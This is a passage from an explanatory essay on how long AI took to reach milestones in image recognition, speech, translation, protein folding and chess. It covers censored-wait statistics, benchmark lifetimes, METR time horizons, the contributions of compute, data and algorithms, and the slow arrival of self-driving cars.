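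The three-year figure for photographs is based on very few people. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained standard comes from five people who tried the task without a time limit. They could make five guesses for each picture, and the median person got 19 percent wrong. The trained standard comes from one person who practised on several hundred pictures and then got 5.1 percent of 1,500 wrong. AlexNet beat the untrained group in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and a later network beat the trained person in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

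Researchers had been working on image classification for at least 14 years before 2012, so the problem took 17 years or more counting from early attempts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 percent error rate as *average* human performance and requires half that rate for superhuman performance, which moves the end date to 2017. The poker dates in the table come from the same source.

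An improvement that is small in human terms can still take AI a long time. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, systems that detect this eye disease in retinal photographs started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. Image classifiers went from the level of untrained people to that of trained people in less than a third of that time.

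### Speech, translation and proteins

*Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952) described a circuit that recognised digits over the telephone with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. It worked for one speaker at a time and needed adjusting for each new voice.

Researchers now usually measure speech recognition by the *word error rate*. They compare a transcript with a carefully checked reference and count the wrong words, the missing words and the extra words:

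word error rate = (wrong + missing + extra) ÷ words in the reference

Sixty-four years after the digit recogniser, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers. On a test of recorded phone calls between strangers, taken from the Switchboard collection, the system's error rate was 5.8 percent and the transcribers' was 5.9 percent. The test has about 21,400 words, so the system made roughly 21 fewer errors.

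IBM disputed the human error rate five months later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported that their best transcriber got 5.1 percent of the words wrong, while IBM's system got 5.5 percent wrong. They called parity "a distant dream" on calls between friends and family, where people speak more casually. On those calls, the transcriber got 6.8 percent of the words wrong and the system got 10.3 percent wrong.

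Both teams had measured human performance, but under different conditions. Microsoft added the recordings to a transcription company's weekly workload without comment, to measure how professionals perform on an ordinary day. IBM hired three transcribers, who listened to each recording several times. A senior colleague checked their work, and IBM compared its system with the best of the three. So the Microsoft system had perhaps matched a professional on a normal working day, but not a careful one with plenty of time. Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, which made the test easier for a machine than one with unfamiliar speakers.

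Machine translation followed a similar pattern. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a system that translated Russian into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The New York Times reported it on the front page the next day. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) said there were no foreseeable limits to the number of words the machine could store. The scientists involved believed that within a few years the system might greatly increase communication, especially on technical subjects.

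In March 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) claimed parity for another Microsoft system. Bilingual judges scored individual sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the meaning of the original. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and those of professional translators. This is a weak standard, because a study with too few scores will fail to find a significant difference between almost any two translations. The team didn't claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

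Later that year, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the comparison under conditions intended to be fairer and found that parity did not hold for texts originally written in Chinese. Researchers have since made the tests harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes an annual competition that now uses documents of several paragraphs and professional annotators. Applying the 2025 standard to translation gives a wait longer than 64 years, even though the machines have improved.

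Of these problems, protein structure prediction has the clearest end point. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which biologists want to predict from the chain's sequence. In *CASP*, a competition that began in 1994, teams predict structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error in the 2020 competition was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

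Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors for the CASP competition, describe the problem in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* as elusive for half a century. The wait was 26 years from the first CASP, or at least about 50 from when the problem became a recognised research question. The standard was laboratory measurement, which can take months or years for a single protein. "Human level" doesn't apply, since nobody can look at a sequence and see the protein's shape.

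### Counting the problems that are still open

Like other lists of milestones, the table at the start of this section leaves out problems that are still open, even though some of them have the longest waits. Statisticians call the wait for an open problem *censored* because we know only its minimum length, such as sixty years for a problem that is still open after sixty years.

Suppose researchers took up five problems. They solved three, after 3, 20 and 49 years, and the other two are still open after 60. The solved problems took an average of (3 + 20 + 49) ÷ 3 = 24 years. That is too low an estimate for all five, because the two open problems have already taken more than twice as long.

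The *Kaplan-Meier estimate* uses the open problems as well. At each date when someone solves a problem, it multiplies the share still open by the fraction of the remaining problems that stayed open:

| Years since the start | Problems still under observation | Solved then | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 49 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

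The median wait is 49 years, the time at which the share of problems still unsolved first falls to half or below. The solved problems took less than half that long on average. Nobody can calculate the average wait for all five, because it depends on when the last two are solved, if they ever are.

With these numbers, we could have found the median by putting the five waits in order and taking the middle one. The method becomes useful when the open problems have different ages. Suppose researchers took up one of the two open problems only 30 years ago. It counts as open at 3 and 20 years but is then dropped from the calculation, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at 49. That leaves two problems at 49 years, and solving one of them cuts the estimated share still open from 60 percent to 30. Treating the newer problem as certain to stay open would give 40 percent, and leaving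 it out altogether would give 25.

The estimate assumes that problems drop out for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. This holds for a problem that drops out only because it is recent, but not for one that researchers abandoned as hopeless. Leaving out abandoned problems would make the estimated waits too short.

Some problems are still unsolved. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute began work in 1966 on Shakey, a robot that could find its way between rooms and push blocks around. Sixty years later, no robot can dependably do the ordinary chores in a home it hasn't seen before. When the company 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for remote human operators to help with chores the robot hadn't learned. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* put machine dexterity below the human level except on specific tasks, though that assessment is several years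 old and robots' hands have improved since.

I. J. Good's 1962 forecast of machines that design better machines is also still open after 64 years. AI systems do a growing part of this work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But it works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. If we follow superhuman StarCraft only as far as AlphaStar's results in 2019, it also counts as open, after 21 years. The table at the start of this section lists it as finished, but at a lower standard.

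Adding unsolved problems to the table would lengthen the typical wait, but nobody knows how many to add. Unlike solved problems, they have no natural limit, since anyone can think of more things machines can't do. As with fallen barriers, a fair count needs a list written beforehand, such as the New Yorker's from 1966.

### Have the waits become shorter?

In AI Impacts' studies, problems with later start dates took less time to solve. Starting from the 1950s, draughts took 38 years and chess took 49. StarCraft took about 20 years from 1998, and photographs took three years from 2012.

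This pattern would appear even if problems were taking as long to solve as before. AI Impacts published the studies in 2020, so a wait that began in 2012 could be on the list only if it ended within eight years. A forty-year wait could be included if it began in 1957 but not if it began in 2012. Statisticians call this *truncation*, and it makes recent waits look short in any list of completed ones.

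Public tests allow a better comparison, because each has a launch date and people can track the ones nobody has beaten. The phone calls in the Microsoft and IBM studies came from a test set assembled in 2000, and the disputed claim of human parity came 16 years later. CASP ran for 26 years before AlphaFold's success in 2020. The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010, and a network passed the trained human standard five years later. The table below lists some more recent benchmarks.

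| Benchmark | Launch and best early score | Latest result | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 98% in early 2026; saturated | About 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025; 24% for the best entry in that year's competition | Effectively saturated by March 2026 | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026; 0.37% | September 2026: 62.7% on the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features | Not saturated on the standard harness after 6 months |
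| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025; about 5% | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected problem set; saturated | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025; below 10% | Not saturated in October 2026 | 21 months so far |

The ARC benchmarks test how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Humanity's Last Exam has thousands of expert questions on many academic subjects.

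The FrontierMath figures aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Across all tiers of FrontierMath, the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. If the errors were spread evenly and every right answer to a flawed problem was marked wrong, a model that scored 5 percent on the old set would have scored about 9 percent without the errors, so the corrections explain very little of the rise. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

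The Kaplan-Meier method also works for these five benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 drops out after six months, before any of the others is saturated, which leaves four. The share not yet saturated falls to 75 percent at 12 months and 50 percent at 14, then stays there until ARC-AGI-1 is saturated after about six years. By the usual rule the median is 14 months, but any figure between 14 months and six years divides the data equally well. Five benchmarks are too few to give a typical lifetime, though they are consistent with Sarma and colleagues' finding that leading benchmarks are often saturated within two years.

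### Tests written just beyond current ability

These lifetimes are not directly comparable with the half-century for chess, because work on chess started much further from its goal. The rules of chess existed long before computers, and programmers had to cover the whole distance from beginner to world champion. People who write a benchmark today set questions slightly harder than current models can answer. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that leading models answered correctly in testing.

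Chess programs gained an average of about 43 rating points a year over the 49 years. Suppose that every few years someone had announced a new benchmark, which was to match opponents rated 100 points above the best program of the day. At that average rate, each benchmark would have lasted about two years and four months. A newspaper in 1980 could have reported that chess benchmarks were falling every couple of years, even though no program would beat the world champion in a match for another 17 years.

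The lifetime of a benchmark therefore depends on how fast machines are improving and how hard the benchmark was for them at launch. It doesn't measure how far machines are from doing everything people can do. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* adds that people test AI mostly on tasks that are easy to evaluate, such as passing a bar exam rather than practising law. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on. Managing a room full of eight-year-olds has no benchmark, so it can't appear in a table of benchmark lifetimes.

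Several of these benchmarks were meant to be more than slightly beyond what AI could do at the time. The mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the first FrontierMath problems in 2024 and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. Tier 4, a harder level that Epoch AI added in 2025, lasted 14 months. ARC Prize expected people to keep learning its new games more efficiently than machines, but that stopped being true within six months. If experts try to write a test that will last for years and it lasts for one, machines have improved faster than those experts expected.

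Humanity's Last Exam fits this reply less well than its name suggests. It was meant to be the last academic exam of its kind, but progress on it was expected to be quick, and the paper says models might plausibly score above 50 percent by the end of 2025. It has still outlasted the test that Tao expected to hold out.

The reply shows that progress on this kind of test is faster than experts expected, but their expectations are an unreliable measure of speed. Progress in chess was slow compared with Simon's forecast, even though the machines were improving steadily. Comparing speeds directly requires a scale that stays the same as the models improve.

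### METR's time horizons

The best attempt at such a scale is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

The time a person needs for the task is t, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its *50 percent time horizon*. With a made-up slope of 0.6, the formula gives a model with a one-hour horizon a 77 percent chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23 percent chance on a four-hour one.

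The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026):

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

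A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours, so it isn't dependable on them. The model may also spend less than five hours on such a task, because a person may need much of that time to read unfamiliar code.

In the January figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Going from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take eight hours requires three doublings, or about 19 months at the first rate and about nine at the second. This is better evidence that waits have shortened than any table of benchmark lifetimes, because the older and newer models are on the same scale and nobody raised the standard as they improved.

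The exact rate is less certain. The January figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, give a doubling time of about 113 days. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If the correction had lowered only Opus 4.5's horizon, and by the full 20 percent, the doubling time would be about 130 days. Later estimates are similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

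METR also has too few long tasks that the best models fail, and it needs many such tasks to estimate the length at which a model fails half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a censored figure, like the wait for a problem that is still open after 60 years. Recording it as exactly 16 hours would make the limit of METR's tasks look like a slowdown in progress in the spring of 2026.

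Longer tasks would remove the ceiling, but they are expensive to make because METR has to pay skilled people for days or weeks of work to time each one. They would still be mostly software tasks. The doubling times are no reason to expect household robots to improve at the same rate, and nobody has a comparable scale for housework.

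## What the years of waiting were spent on

A long wait in the past is a reason to expect another only if its cause is still there. Suppose a task needs a thousand times more computing power than researchers have. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so they will wait about twenty years if computing power doubles every two years, but just over four if it doubles every five months. If they also lack a good idea of how to do the task, faster computers may not shorten the wait at all.

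Anyone who bases a forecast on past delays has to know what the earlier researchers lacked. It could have been computing power, data, an idea, or enough people and money.

### How speed became chess strength

Chess is the clearest case of waiting for computing power. A faster machine examines more positions in the same time, so it can search further ahead. Hsu's figure is a thousandfold more positions for every four moves, so a machine has to be about 5.6 times as fast to search one move further.

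In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much searching one move deeper helped his chess machine, Belle, by having versions of it play each other at different search depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Belle gained roughly 200 rating points for each extra move between depths of three and nine. If a machine 5.6 times as fast gains 200 points, one ten times as fast should gain about 267.

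The historical record gives a similar figure. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with about 242 more rating points:

rating gain = 242 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 rating points, so steady progress in chess required exponential growth in computing. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. To produce that gain alone, computing power would have had to grow by about 50 percent a year, or double every 20 months, which is roughly how fast chips were improving. On this account, chips that improved twice as fast would have cut the 49-year wait about in half.

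The formula is only an average. Heinz ran 17,150 games with another program, at depths from five moves to beyond Belle's nine. He found that searching an extra move ahead helped less as the search got deeper.

### How much of the progress was computing?

Thompson, Ge and Manso found that computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in chess performance but only 49 percent in Go. The figure ranged from 49 to 94 percent across the five fields they studied, which also included weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

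Go has a lower figure partly because a player has around 250 legal moves to choose from, so looking one move further takes far more computation than in chess. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position either, so for decades faster computers mostly searched more positions that they couldn't evaluate well.

These percentages measure only how closely performance followed computing power. Programmers also improved their software over the same decades, which may account for some of the performance gains.

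*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) separates the effect of hardware from that of software by comparing versions of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, released about eight years apart. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Over the same period, a good home computer became about eight times as fast. Software therefore supplied five doublings and hardware three, which makes hardware's share three-eighths, or 38 percent. Hippke's own estimate, which uses ratings, is 30 to 50 percent. He tested only fast games, and these years came long after Deep Blue, so his result doesn't refute the 88 percent figure for hardware, but it makes a software share of only 12 percent hard to believe.

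Hippke had earlier run a newer program on older hardware. He estimated that Stockfish 8, from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. In 1997, Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach that level. Better software could therefore have produced a champion machine sooner and for much less money.

It is unclear whether anyone in 1994 could have written that software. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that some of the knowledge in modern programs came from playing very large numbers of games on large computers. He wants to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Software adapted in this way can't have come before the computers themselves.

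How much credit goes to computing power and how much to algorithms also depends on the target score. Epoch AI studied about a hundred image classifiers and attributed roughly 45 percent of their progress to computing power, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, with a plausible range of four to 25 months. But under a different method that fixes a target score, the estimated speed of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold depending on the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, so algorithms get nearly all the credit.

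### Computing power then and now

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) tracks the computing power developers have used to train 121 notable systems since 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. After that it doubled every four to nine months, because developers were also spending more on chips. For leading language models, training compute now grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

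The table shows how long a tenfold increase takes at these rates and at some slower ones that may follow.

| Growth in training compute | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 2010 | 17 to 29 months | 4.7 to 8 years |
| Leading language models now | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| If training runs stop getting longer | 6.5 months | 1.8 years |
| If it grows only as fast as chip sales | 9 months | 2.5 years |
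| If it grows 3 to 4 times more slowly than now | 16 to 21 months | 4.3 to 5.8 years |

The slower rates correspond to limits that developers may soon reach. Some of the recent growth came from longer training runs, whose length has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

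Chip supply sets another limit. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that their growth will depend on total production once they hold a large share of the world's chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year. Larger data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Meta planned four to five years for a site about five times as large.

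The last row comes from a forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, which predicts that growth will slow that much after 2027 to 2029, returning to about its pace before 2010. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* is more optimistic. It estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity as the first limit. That is 400 times the size of the run behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest Epoch AI lists, and fivefold growth a year would reach it in under four years.

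So if overcoming a barrier takes a hundred times more training compute, the wait should be much shorter than in the 1980s. If it takes a million times more, developers would probably run into these limits first.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested another explanation for the long waits, that many AI breakthroughs had been delayed by a lack of good training data. He looked up the age of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six well-known successes.

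| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994: "human-level" speech recognition | 10 | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 14 | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 17 | 0 |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 20 | 1 |
| 2014: near-human image classification | 25 | 4 |
| 2015: human parity on 29 Atari games | 23 | 2 |
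| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages match his "about eighteen years" and "less than three", but some of the entries are doubtful. He says the 1994 system reached human level on *spontaneous* speech, but its data was people reading Wall Street Journal articles and other texts aloud. Twenty-two years later, Microsoft and IBM were still arguing about whether a machine had matched people at transcribing phone calls.

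Deep Blue is also an odd example because its strength came mainly from its chips and handwritten evaluation function, though its database of 700,000 grandmaster games helped in the opening. The Atari "dataset" was software that let programs play video games that had been around for decades.

Removing the speech and chess entries strengthens the pattern. The other four algorithms average 21 years old, and their datasets average less than two. The bigger problem is that data may not have been the missing input. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as its breakthrough, perhaps only because nobody had bothered to collect it until everything else was ready. The same method would also make hardware look like the missing input for Deep Blue, because its chips were new in 1997.

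The averages also rest on only six chosen cases, so adding one can change them a lot. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that opened in 1971, 49 years before its success, and it used a design related to the transformer, which was then three years old. With AlphaFold as a seventh case, the average age of the datasets rises from 2.7 years to 9.3, and the average age of the algorithms falls to 16. One could fairly count the archive's age from a later date, since it was tiny in 1971 and became useful only much later, but then the age of a dataset depends on when someone decides that it was big enough.

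The six cases prove that a breakthrough doesn't always need a new algorithm, since an old one can go unused, or at least unappreciated, for twenty years. But they can't show how often a lack of data caused the delay. For that, we'd also need the cases in which researchers had an old algorithm and a big new dataset but made little progress.

Wissner-Gross also wrote in 2016 that we might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines to pass standardised exams in a few years, if we trained them on the right data. Machines do pass such exams now, so he was right that it would happen soon, but data wasn't the only thing missing. These machines use the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone was using when he wrote.

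According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), many efficiency gains credited to algorithms may come from better data. One technique is to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability and took about 3 percent as much computing power to train. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on.

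### Waiting for an idea, or for the means to use it

These two kinds of waiting can be hard to tell apart, as the history of neural networks shows. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a method for training networks with several layers. After a wrong answer, the computer works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts that connection slightly. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues were using it to recognise handwritten digits.

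AlexNet used the same basic method in 2012, when it was 26 years old, but learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics chips. It also used a few newer techniques, so the wait wasn't purely for data and computing power.

For much of that time, many researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. The mistake was understandable, because a good method performs about as badly as a bad one when researchers lack the means to use it. A faster computer would not have fixed the 1954 translation system, though, because it would only have applied the same six grammar rules faster.

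Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much newer ideas help at different scales. They trained small language models using either the transformer or the LSTM, a design from the 1990s that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got bigger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

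Gundlach and colleagues also removed smaller inventions from the transformer one at a time. Most of these had made training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together had made it less than ten times as efficient. The researchers then extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Two changes accounted for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a better rule, from 2022, for dividing computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text.

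If this is right, someone who had invented the transformer in 1995 might not have noticed how good it was, because on the computers of the time it would have been only slightly better than the alternatives. Researchers may have been waiting for computers powerful enough to show which idea was best, even if they seemed to be waiting for the idea itself.

The evidence is thin, though. The test models had at most 29 million adjustable values, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude in computing power. The conclusion also leaves out data quality and everything developers do after the initial training.

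Some recent ideas have improved AI with much less extra computing. One analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page found that training models to reason at length was as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Another explains why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Anyone forecasting from training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

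### Algorithms that improved and algorithms that didn't

If progress depends on ideas, it helps to know how often good ones arrive. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected the histories of 113 *algorithm families*, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. They used 57 textbooks to choose the families and more than 1,137 research papers to date the improvements. Neil Thompson also co-wrote the chess and Go study and the experiment with small language models.

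Sorting a list is one such family. A simple method called bubble sort takes roughly n² steps for a list of n items, while merge sort takes roughly n × log₂ n. For a thousand items, merge sort needs about a hundred times fewer steps. For a million items, it needs about 50,000 times fewer. Better algorithms therefore help more on bigger problems, and the comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

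| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand items | 18% | 6% |
| One million items | 30% | 15% |
| One billion items | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Most of the gains came in large, rare steps. For example, the obvious way to build a certain kind of search tree takes exponentially more steps as the problem grows. Donald Knuth published a much faster method in 1971. Two other researchers published an even faster one the same year, and nobody has found a fundamentally faster exact method since.

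An average waiting time for ideas would be nearly useless when they arrive this irregularly. Someone watching the search-tree problem in 1971 would have expected rapid progress, but the years since would lead them to expect none. Chips are much easier to forecast because they improve smoothly.

The study covers only problems with an exact answer that the algorithm is guaranteed to find, so it leaves out chess programs and neural networks. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found a smoother pattern in six fields, where gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. The rare big steps may be typical of exact mathematical problems, while programs that only have to perform well can improve through small adjustments.

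### People, money and help from AI

Measuring a wait in years treats a year when ten people worked on a problem the same as a year when ten thousand did. The 64 years for machine translation include the period after 1966, when the US government cancelled its funding, so part of that wait was time when people weren't trying very hard.

Nobody has good figures for the effort spent on most of the famous problems. Even chess lacked them in 2021, when Christiano offered a small cash prize for a plausible estimate of how much people had ever invested in improving chess programs. Effort on AI as a whole has clearly grown, but a twentyfold rise in private investment doesn't make progress twenty times faster, because researchers get in each other's way and tend to find the easy improvements first. Sherry and Thompson found that people improved 34 percent of the known algorithm families in the 1970s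 and a smaller share in later decades, despite there being far more computer scientists by then, though some of those algorithms were already as good as they could be.

AI systems now do some of the work themselves. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though it used its own models for that rating. OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" the same month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

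These figures measure how much work AI does, and progress need not speed up in proportion. If AI writes the code in a tenth of the time but researchers still wait a week for each experiment to finish, they get answers only slightly sooner. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

A newer outside estimate is higher. According to Globaia's summary, METR guessed in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thinks AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. The higher estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic,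 since a recent doubling may not have lasted long enough to count as sustained.

Code from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged work that took very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. This fourfold rise covers one kind of output from one project, and it doesn't measure how much faster the models themselves are improving.

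If AI did all the research, each improvement could speed up the next one. Epoch AI says existing estimates aren't enough to tell whether such a loop would accelerate or die out. If the best ideas help only in very large models, as the experiments with small ones suggest, automated researchers would still have to wait for chips. In another Epoch AI report, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back millions of automated researchers.

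### Finding the missing input

For any current barrier, then, a forecaster should ask which input is missing and how fast it is growing. A practical test is to give the existing method more computing power or data. If performance rises steadily, the method probably just needs more of the same, but if it levels off well short of the goal, researchers probably need a different method.

This worked in advance for chess. Ken Thompson recalled in 2005 that, by his rough calculations in the early 1980s, a program searching 12 or 13 moves ahead would play at about world-championship level. Deep Blue normally searched about 12. The same test would have been rightly discouraging for the Go programs of the time, because Go needed a new way to score positions, but nobody could have used the test to predict when someone would find one.

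Long software tasks currently look more like chess. METR's time horizons have risen steadily as developers added computing power, data and better training methods, and all three inputs are still growing quickly. Anyone who expects this barrier to last for decades has to explain which of them will run out.

Household robots seem to be short of training data. Developers could train language models on trillions of words that people had written for their own purposes, but hardly anyone has recorded the exact movements and forces involved in doing the laundry. Companies have to collect that data themselves, partly by having people operate robots remotely. If data is the main thing missing, the wait depends on how many robots they can put to work, and neither the sixty years since Shakey nor the fivefold annual growth in training compute helps much in predicting its length.

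Erdil suggests that the missing input may be a learning method as good as the brain's, which is even harder to forecast. Researchers can count their chips and recordings, but they can't tell how close they are to an idea nobody has had. More people than ever are looking for it, now with help from AI. That is a reason to expect a shorter wait than in the past, but it isn't enough to calculate how long the wait will be.

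## From first demonstration to dependable use

The waits for chess and photographs ended when a machine reached a stated level in games or on a test. But even after researchers find the missing input and a machine first does a task, there is often a second wait, sometimes of years, before people can rely on it for routine use without supervision. This wait was very short for chess programs, because a program that wins matches is ready to sell and its blunders hurt nobody. For self-driving cars, it has lasted about forty years so far.

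### Self-driving cars since 1986

In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. The next year, at a robotics conference in Santa Cruz, Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Brooks, who was at the conference, calls that demonstration monumental.

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. Before that, a friend at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, took him for a half-hour drive around Palo Alto. The car drove on highways and ordinary streets, and nobody had to take over. In June 2025 Karpathy dated the ride to 2013 and said it had made him think self-driving was imminent, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*. Four months later he told Patel that the ride was in "2014 or something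 like that".

Other people in the industry also expected driverless cars soon. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driver's licence. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2015 that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2017 he said that people would be able to sleep in them in about two years, and in 2019 that a million cars would need no human attention by the following year. Brooks responded by predicting that, at the end of 2020, the public would still be unable to hail a Tesla taxi without a safety driver on ordinary streets. He was right. Tesla did not open such rides to the public until January 2026, in Austin, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*.

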